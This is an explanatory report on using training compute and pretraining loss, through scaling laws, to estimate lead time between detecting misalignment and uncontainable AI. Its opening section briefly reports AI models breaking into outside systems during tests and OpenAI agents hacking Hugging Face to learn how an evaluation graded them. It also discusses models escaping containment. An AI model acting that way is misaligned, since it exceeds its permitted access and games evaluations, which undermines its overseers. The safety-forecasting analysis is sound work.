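# Training Compute and Pretraining Loss as Measures of Distance to Dangerous AI

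## What it means to measure distance to dangerous AI in compute or loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Pretraining loss is the model's average error when it predicts text, which it learns to do in the first and most general stage of training. Forecasters, AI companies and lawmakers use both quantities to describe how advanced a model is. Some also use them to describe how far AI still is from being dangerous, for instance by saying that a system they fear would need a hundred times as much compute as the largest training run so far.

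The practical question behind such statements is how much warning time there would be. Suppose researchers find that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, but is still too weak to do much to achieve them. The warning time is how long it then takes until somebody trains a model that nobody could contain.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes another incident, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to learn how an evaluation was grading them. People disagree about how alarming these incidents are. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk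 Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. That reason would no longer hold if models became capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

Estimates of how long that will be are short and imprecise. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow, and thought humans would have little chance of controlling it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a period of months.

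A better answer needs a scale that covers both the model in which researchers detected the problem and the model that nobody could contain. The second model does not exist yet, so it must be possible to place a model on the scale before anyone builds it. Training compute and pretraining loss are the two main candidates.

### Counting the work of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training adjusts their values. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards, including further training on chosen examples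 and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

Training compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the chip would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

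There are two ways to estimate the total for a model. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time, and the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reached, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put at 20% to 60% in practice. The other starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

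Researchers call this the 6ND rule, after the usual symbols for parameters (N) and tokens (D). *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains the factor of six. For each token, making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6.

For example, Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure that *ÜberWeb* (2026) gives. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and for these models only the active parameters count. By the same paper's figures, Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Qwen3-8B. Using all 400 billion parameters in the calculation would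 overestimate its training compute about thirtyfold.

Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, takes more compute per token than pretraining because the model must first generate the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore counts 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, and 10 if a second, reference model also has to process the text. Conventions differ on whether training compute includes post-training, so a figure is ambiguous unless we know which convention it follows. Heim and Koessler recommend counting pretraining alone, partly because the fitted relations between compute and performance describe pretraining. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to changing the final model's parameters.

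### Orders of magnitude

Training runs differ so much in size that people compare them on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase is one step, called an order of magnitude (OOM). The table puts four models on this scale. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the smallest, a European Commission example with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. The figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B comes from Erben and colleagues. The figure for xAI's Grok 4 comes from the research group Epoch AI, which lists it as the largest known training run.

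| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Position (log₁₀) | OOMs below Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's example | 7.5 × 10²² | 22.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 24.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 25.6 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 26.7 | 0 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal ratios. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP is a step of one order of magnitude (OOM), the same as going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, although it adds a hundred times as many operations. A doubling is 0.3 OOMs and a factor of five is 0.7. Modest measurement errors are also small on this scale. Erben and colleagues found that estimates from the hardware method and the 6ND rule differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is only 0.15 OOMs. Errors of that size hardly matter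 when a gap is several OOMs wide.

### Pretraining loss

At every position in a text, a language model gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is measured in nats, or in bits if the logarithm is base 2. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat" and the model is predicting the last word. If it gave "mat" a probability of 0.5, its loss on that word is 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit. The loss is 2.30 nats at a probability of 0.1, 4.61 nats at 0.01, and zero only at 1.

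Pretraining loss, technically called cross-entropy, is the average of this quantity over a large body of text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Over three words to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the average is 2.53 nats. If it had given the last word 0.02 instead, the average would be 2.30.

No model gets its average loss down to zero, because text is not fully predictable. "The cat sat on the" could be followed by "mat" or "sofa". Researchers who fit formulas to the loss therefore include a constant, called the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, as *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) does. The constant depends on the text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fitted an irreducible loss of about 1.84 for FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and about 1.69 for FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered version. A loss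 of 1.90 would be about 0.06 above the irreducible loss on FineWeb, but about 0.21 above it on FineWeb-Edu. Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

### The compute gap and lead time

With a scale in hand, the opening question becomes one about two points. The warning point is the position at which misalignment first becomes detectable. The danger point is the position at which an AI could no longer be contained. If C_warning and C_danger are the amounts of training compute at those points, the compute gap D (no relation to the D in 6ND) is

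D = log₁₀(C_danger / C_warning)

If misalignment first appears at 10²⁷ FLOP and containment fails at 10²⁹, then D = 2, and the dangerous model takes a hundred times as much compute as the first worrying one. A model halfway between them on a log scale, at 10²⁸ FLOP, has a tenth of the dangerous model's compute. The gap can also be expressed as a fall in loss, in nats, or in effective compute, which adjusts for improvements in training methods since a reference year. Writers should therefore always specify which kind of compute a gap in OOMs refers to.

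Lead time is the calendar time between reaching the warning point and reaching the danger point. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) used the same logic for the time between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could perform all of them. Lead time is roughly distance divided by average speed. If the largest training runs keep growing by 0.7 OOMs a year, the trend reported in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a two-OOM gap takes a little under three years to cross.

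The time available to respond starts when misalignment becomes detectable, which may be well before anyone detects it, and any delay in detection leaves less of that time. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026. The company's first scan missed the relevant transcripts, and it didn't find the incident until August.

Anthropic's July 2026 models may already have passed a warning point for a related risk, that AI takes over AI research, while still being some way from the danger point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which evaluates advanced models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

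### Why compute and loss

Tests of what models can do can become too easy to measure distance to danger, even though they seem a more natural measure than compute or loss. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper bound on its abilities without more hard tasks. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". Compute has no maximum value. Loss has a minimum, but models approach it in smaller and smaller steps rather than reaching it suddenly, as they can with a perfect test score.

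Compute can also be used to compare models many generations apart. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of the leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and Erben and colleagues put the growth over a decade at eight orders of magnitude. It would be hard to write one exam informative about models at both ends of that range.

Developers can also estimate compute before training begins. Erben and colleagues think a company typically knows one to three weeks before the final pretraining run whether the model will cross a legal threshold. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the model. Nobody can measure loss until training is under way, although developers can forecast it from smaller runs. Advance estimates matter more than usual for a danger point, because directly testing whether a model can be contained requires building it.

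Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds, but they call compute a crude proxy for a model's abilities and an even cruder one for risk. They recommend using it as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. A filter can be fairly rough and still work, but a measure of distance has to meet stricter conditions. Current models and dangerous AI must both be placed correctly on the scale, and a step of a given size must mean about the same beyond existing models as it does among them.

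### Six assumptions

Suppose someone claims that researchers have detected misalignment in a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, that the danger point is two orders of magnitude away, and that there is therefore a little under three years to prepare. This claim rests on a chain of six assumptions.

1. More compute lowers loss predictably. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 200 times larger than Grok 4's, so anything said about it is an extrapolation. Stating the distance in loss does not avoid this, since chips and budgets translate into compute first and into loss only through some fitted relation.

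2. Loss determines abilities. People fear what a model can do, and predicting text well is not in itself dangerous. The claim needs models with equal loss to have roughly equal abilities, including the ones that would help an AI escape control.

3. Better methods can be counted as extra compute. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Davidson suggests that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with the software of 2020, and multiplies accordingly. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* poses its question in the same currency. This works if an older method with enough compute would have arrived at about the same place.

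4. Nothing important happens off the scale. A model's abilities also depend on its post-training, on how much computation it may use while answering, and on the tools it has. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use. Somebody who counts only pretraining has to assume that such things add little, or that they rise in step with it.

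5. Warning and danger are points on the scale, with a knowable gap between them. The warning also has to come first. Davidson says that his framework can forecast economic milestones but cannot predict when an AI will have situational awareness or be superhuman at deception, and these seem closer to what a danger point is about. Among the limitations that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists is that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which could leave almost no gap at all. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points the other way. It argues that any disaster that could serve as a warning would almost have to come from a much weaker AI than the one to fear, and that people might well draw the wrong lesson from it.

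6. The gap converts to time at a known rate. The "little under three years" takes 0.7 OOMs a year from the recent past and applies it to years in which budgets, chips and the pace of research could all change. At half that rate the same two OOMs would last nearly six years, and at two OOMs a year they would be gone in one.

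## How training compute turns into lower pretraining loss

A developer with more compute can spend it on a larger model, on more text, or on some of each. The most widely used formula for what this does to the loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models at DeepMind, the largest with 16 billion parameters:

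L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the pretraining loss in nats per token, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in the 6ND rule. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the losses of finished training runs.

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor of the text would have. The term A/N^a is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters. It shrinks as the model grows, but would remain even if training were perfect. The term B/D^b is the penalty for learning from a limited amount of text in a limited number of steps. The reducible loss is the sum of these two penalties.

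Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They trained their model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 0.083 nats and the text penalty is 0.163 nats. Adding both to E gives a loss of about 1.94 nats.

### Dividing compute between size and text

By the 6ND rule, a budget of C FLOP pays for D = C/(6N) tokens, so a larger model gets less text. Substituting this into the formula gives

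L − E = A/N^a + B × (6N/C)^b

The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero. After rearranging, that condition is

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more text would. Combining the condition with 6ND = C gives the best model size and the best amount of text for any budget:

N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b))

If we put these back into the formula, both penalties turn out to shrink as the same power of compute. The reducible loss of a well-divided budget is therefore

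L − E = K × C^(−ab/(a+b))

where K is a constant. With the published values, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 ≈ 0.154. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70, so each OOM removes about 30% of whatever reducible loss is left.

### The loss at each order of magnitude

The table shows this calculation for budgets from 10²⁴ to 10²⁹ FLOP. The first pair of columns uses the published constants, and the second uses corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024).

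| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, published constants | Fall from previous row | Loss, corrected constants | Fall from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.911 | – | 1.960 | – |
| 10²⁵ | 1.845 | 0.066 | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.799 | 0.046 | 1.880 | 0.032 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.767 | 0.032 | 1.859 | 0.021 |
| 10²⁸ | 1.744 | 0.023 | 1.845 | 0.014 |
| 10²⁹ | 1.728 | 0.016 | 1.835 | 0.009 |

With the published constants, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.066 nats. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP lowers it by half as much and takes a hundred times as many additional operations.

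Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI made the correction without the original data. They reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied a best ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla on 20 and the team's two other methods supported roughly that figure.

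There were two causes. The paper had rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text penalty by about 13% for a typical run. And the fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit, as the original team later confirmed. The refitted formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and its best ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter. The compute exponent rises to 0.178, so each OOM now removes 34% of the reducible loss instead of 30%. There is much less of it to remove, however, because the irreducible loss has gone up by 0.13 nats.

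The difference between the published and corrected constants matters most at the budgets forecasters care about. Under the published constants, a run of about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, would reach a loss of 1.817, but under the corrected constants no amount of compute can get below that loss. A loss of 1.845 takes 10²⁵ FLOP under the published constants and 10²⁸ under the corrected ones, a difference of three orders of magnitude between two fits to largely the same experiments.

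The corrected irreducible loss is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03 nats, nearly as large as the 0.04 nats of reducible loss left in their formula at 10²⁷ FLOP. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) raised or lowered every model's parameter count in the data by a fixed amount and refitted. Their estimates of the irreducible loss ranged from 1.565 to 1.897.

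It is also unclear what E refers to. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, meaning its inherent unpredictability. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points out that natural language has no intrinsic entropy, because there is no true generating process from which to calculate it. E is then just the value at which a fitted curve levels off.

### Equal steps in compute are unequal steps in loss

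In the previous section's example, the warning comes at 10²⁷ FLOP and the danger at 10²⁹. Those two OOMs lower the loss by 0.039 nats with the published constants and 0.023 with the corrected ones. If the warning had come at 10²⁵ and the danger at 10²⁷, the same two OOMs would have lowered it by 0.079 or 0.053 nats. So a gap that stays constant in OOMs shrinks in nats as models grow.

As loss falls, a gap of the same size in nats corresponds to more OOMs of compute. The next table shows how much more compute it takes to lower the loss by 0.05 nats from different starting points.

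| Starting compute (FLOP) | OOMs needed, published constants | OOMs needed, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 10²⁷ | 3.0 | impossible |

Someone who expects danger a fixed number of nats after the first warning should therefore find a late warning reassuring, since the remaining fall in loss takes more compute. A late warning is no reason for reassurance if they instead expect danger a fixed number of OOMs of compute later. The formula doesn't show which expectation is right, because that depends on which abilities come with a given fall in loss.

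Stating gaps as a share of the reducible loss would avoid the mismatch. Two OOMs of compute always remove about 51% of it with the published constants and 56% with the corrected ones. But placing a model on this scale requires knowing the irreducible loss, which is the least certain number in the formula.

### Kaplan, Hoffmann and an expensive disagreement

Two years before Hoffmann's paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss fell smoothly with compute over more than seven OOMs. Unlike Hoffmann's, their formula had no irreducible loss, although they noted that the curve must flatten eventually. The whole loss fell as C^(−0.050), or about 11% per OOM. Starting from a loss of 1.9, that would be a drop of 0.2 nats, three times what Hoffmann's published constants give for the step from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵.

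Leaving out the irreducible loss distorts the rest of the fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without it, and the two exponents for model size differed by nearly a factor of two.

The disagreement over how to divide compute between model size and training text affected developers most. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.73, so most new compute should go into parameters. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Large models of the next two years fit that advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

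Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher across a wide range of tasks. (Counted as an efficiency gain, the change was worth a factor of 3.7 in compute by 2023, according to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.)

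Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text changes the parameters, explained their disagreement with Kaplan's team. Developers usually lower it during training, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing Kaplan's method and then changing one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. In their reproduction on a large web data set, the best model size grew as C^0.835, close to the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before adjusting it to 0.73.

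Counting the compute used by the model's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually, lowered it to 0.60. The original warm-up was so long that small models had used the amount of compute best suited to their size before it ended. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, as Hoffmann's team had suggested, lowered the exponent only to 0.57. Finally, Porian and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each model size, this time without lowering the learning rate during training, and got 0.497, close to Hoffmann's figure of about 0.5.

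Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a compatible answer without training large models. They used Hoffmann's formula to simulate models in Kaplan's size range, left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, as Kaplan's team had, and recovered an exponent close to 0.73. In both explanations, the discrepancy comes from the small models. The omitted last layer accounts for about 10% of the compute of the larger models that Porian and colleagues trained, but about 90% for the smallest.

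### How far a fitted law can be extended

Large models are expensive, so researchers want to work with small ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked how small these models can be. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions on larger models with up to 268 million.

Whether a scaling law appeared depended mostly on hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and the amount of text per update. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations and kept the best result at each size. With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one, and with 64, a law appeared but was imprecise. They needed 256 to get an accurate law.

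Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore raises the losses of small models more than those of large ones, which can make the fitted curve too steep and overstate the benefit of further compute. Tuning small models takes little compute, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

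Lourie and colleagues tested even the accurate law only on models up to eight times larger than the largest used to fit it. By the 6ND rule, the largest runs in their study took a little over 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude less than Grok 4. When they fitted the law to separate samples of their small runs, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

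Assumptions about irreducible loss can change which network appears better at large sizes. In one comparison, two versions of the same network differed in where certain layers go. The second was projected to overtake the first at sizes beyond those tested if each version had its own irreducible loss, but not if they shared one.

The problem remains even with data from larger models. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from earlier work, including Hoffmann's reconstructed data and runs from Meta's Llama 3. For each set, they searched for versions of the formula that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure, then extended them to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 (1.1 to 2.2 OOMs).

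Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure stops before it reaches the best fit, and a more thorough search usually narrows it. But on artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the best possible that still differed by a factor of 75.

Even for a developer with data from runs of Grok 4's size, forecasting the loss at 10²⁹ FLOP requires an extrapolation of similar length. The uncertainty in the compute needed to reach a given loss could be as wide as the two-OOM gap. A company planning a run ten times larger than its last one can make a much more reliable forecast. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), uncertainty in the exponent adds to the forecast error in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the data. The paper also warns that a change in the data or the training method can change the curve itself, and developers change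 both between generations of models.

### Why two companies' losses are not comparable

Everything so far concerns models that one team trained and tested in the same way. If two different companies report losses of 1.90 and 2.38, the model with the higher loss is not necessarily worse.

One reason is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose both models assign the same probability to a passage of 1,000 characters, for a total loss of 475 nats. If the first company's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, its model's loss is 475/250 = 1.90 nats per token. If the second company's tokenizer splits it into 200 longer tokens, its model's loss is 475/200 ≈ 2.38 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues noted that some constants in their formulas depended on the tokenizer and had no fundamental meaning.

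We can remove this difference by dividing by characters instead of tokens:

bits per character = total loss in nats / (number of characters × ln 2)

Both companies then get 475/(1,000 × 0.693) ≈ 0.69. Bits per byte works the same way, with the length of the text measured in bytes.

Reported loss also depends on the test text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla on 19 kinds of text and reported losses of 0.337 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub, 0.667 on general web pages and 1.111 on mathematics problems. A company could roughly halve its reported loss by testing on code instead of web pages. The irreducible loss also varies with the test text, as it does between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu.

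Testing two models on the same text makes their losses easier to compare, but a model does better on text that resembles its training data. Jurassic-1, which has more than twice as many parameters as Chinchilla, had a higher loss than Chinchilla on most kinds of text they were both tested on, but a lower loss on mathematics problems and logs from a technical chat channel. The mix of text in the test could therefore affect which model has the lower average loss.

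Kaplan and colleagues found that evaluating models on a different kind of text from their training data added a roughly constant amount to the loss, so one family of models can be tracked on almost any text. But the constant can differ between companies that train on different mixtures, and a single comparison is not enough to separate that difference from a real difference in quality.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives losses for two Chinese companies' models before post-training, under the same test settings. Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Base scored 0.638 bits per byte and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scored 0.682. The estimated irreducible loss is 0.593, so DeepSeek's model had about twice as much reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes 91 times as much compute under Hoffmann's published constants and 49 times as much under the corrected ones. This does not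 show that Moonshot is nearly two OOMs ahead, because the calculation attributes to compute any advantage that comes from Moonshot's choice of training text.

Lourie and colleagues similarly think that loss can stand for ability only as long as the pretraining data stay the same. A danger point stated in nats therefore has to specify the test text and, strictly, the training data, although no one can specify that data for a model that doesn't exist yet.

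### Too little text, or far more than the optimum

The compute-optimal law assumes that developers can always get more new text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on fewer tokens than their collection contained, so they did not run out. In their projections, the need for text grows quickly with compute. By one of their methods, the best model at 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have a trillion parameters and need 26.5 trillion tokens. At 1.75 × 10²⁸ FLOP, it would have ten trillion parameters and need 292 trillion tokens.

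If text runs out, extra compute can only go into a larger model. The size penalty keeps shrinking but the text penalty stays the same, so the irreducible loss in effect becomes E + B/D^b. Kaplan and colleagues had already observed diminishing returns when they held either size or text fixed and increased the other.

Suppose that no developer can get more than 36 trillion tokens of useful text, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B. With the corrected constants, that is about the ideal amount for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's. Two more OOMs of compute would lower the loss by 0.026 nats if the text grew to the ideal 340 trillion tokens, but by 0.019 if it stayed at 36 trillion. With the text still capped at that amount, unlimited compute could then lower the loss by only another 0.005. Developers can also train on the same text several times, but the formula treats every token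 as new, so it cannot give the value of a repeated one.

A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Many developers train small models on much more text than this because small models are cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 4,500 tokens per parameter. If the corrected formula holds at this extreme ratio and for Alibaba's text, the model's reducible loss is 0.196 nats, nearly all of it due to the model's small size. A compute-optimal run would reach the same loss with about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of what Alibaba used. So if researchers found the first signs of misalignment in a model like this one, and the dangerous model were compute-optimal, loss would fall as much between them as between two compute-optimal models with a compute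 gap one OOM wider.

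## How pretraining loss relates to what a model can do

Pretraining loss helps to measure the distance to dangerous AI only if it indicates what models can do. This raises the separate questions of whether models with equal loss have equal abilities and whether anyone can forecast an ability from loss before it appears.

Pretraining loss could track a dangerous ability even if nobody knew the loss at which that ability appears. Suppose every model with a loss below 1.85 could break out of a secure data centre, and no model with a higher loss could. Models with equal losses would then be equally able to break out, and it would make sense to state a danger point in nats. But tests on models with losses of 1.90 and 1.87 would come back negative, and nobody would know where the danger point was.

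### Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

The definition of pretraining loss doesn't guarantee that two models with the same loss can do the same things. When a model answers a question, its probability of giving the right answer is e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its loss on that answer to that question. Pretraining loss is an average over all the training text, most of which has nothing to do with the question, so two models could have the same pretraining loss and very different values of ℓ.

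In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch. All had the same network design and tokenizer and learned from the same collection of text, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The team saved a copy of each every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies. Another 28 models had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and trained on between 33 and 500 billion tokens.

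The tests were 12 benchmarks, six in each language. They included TriviaQA (trivia questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a described event), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as history and law) and GSM8K (math word problems).

Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss and found that the results for models of different sizes fell on one curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained briefly if their losses were the same. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score. The weakest correlation, on MMLU, was −0.80.

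On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start of training. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The 28 smaller models, which had less training, stayed close to chance on all four.

Published results for Meta's original LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, mostly fell on a common curve too. The exception was the largest model early in its training, which did worse than smaller models with the same loss.

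Du and colleagues kept the training text fixed, so a loss of 2.2 on their mixture has no particular meaning for Grok 4. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated which differences between models matter. Using more than 6,000 saved copies of models, they compared loss on general text with loss on the right answers to benchmark questions. The two followed a simple relation:

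L_task − E_task ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ

The E terms are the irreducible losses on each kind of text, and K and κ are constants the researchers fitted. Changing the model's size, learning rate, tokenizer or the length of text it could take in at once barely moved the curve. Replacing the usual transformer network with Mamba, which works quite differently, also had little effect. Changing the pretraining text moved the curve a lot, as three of their models with about 420 million parameters show.

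| Model | Pretraining text | Average loss on five general texts | Average loss on five benchmarks | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |

C4 is a general collection of web pages, while FineWeb-Edu is filtered for educational content. The two Llama models are equally good at predicting general text, but their losses on MMLU answers differ by 3.1 nats, a factor of about 22 in probability. The two models trained on C4 resemble each other much more closely, despite their different designs.

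These are losses on the right answers rather than benchmark scores. One Mamba model never beat guessing on ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, even though its loss on the right answers fell as predicted. By this measure, a model can get steadily closer to an ability without yet having any of it.

*Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, is the most recent check. It compared their two versions of a network with the data held fixed, and benchmark scores followed the same trend against loss in both. However, the models were small, and the researchers had to choose benchmarks easy enough for such models to make progress on, so the result is weak evidence about difficult abilities.

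There is also a counterexample in which the data did stay the same. Many leading models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of these models on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 in use for each token.

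Adding experts always lowered the pretraining loss, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag rose as the loss fell. On GSM8K, adding experts helped only up to a point, beyond which performance could get worse even as the loss kept falling. Among models with equal loss, those that used more experts per token were better at mathematics. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering removed this difference.

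*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports a milder version of the same effect. Loss tracked errors closely on most tasks, but on some tasks, models that used a smaller share of their parameters did worse than their loss would suggest. This may be because these models do less computation per token when they answer. If so, the effect might shrink in larger training runs, where the best models use more parameters per token.

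Equal loss is good evidence of equal abilities when one team trains similar models on the same text, but much weaker evidence when the models come from different companies or generations. The first model to show warning signs and a later one that nobody can contain will probably differ in both training text and design.

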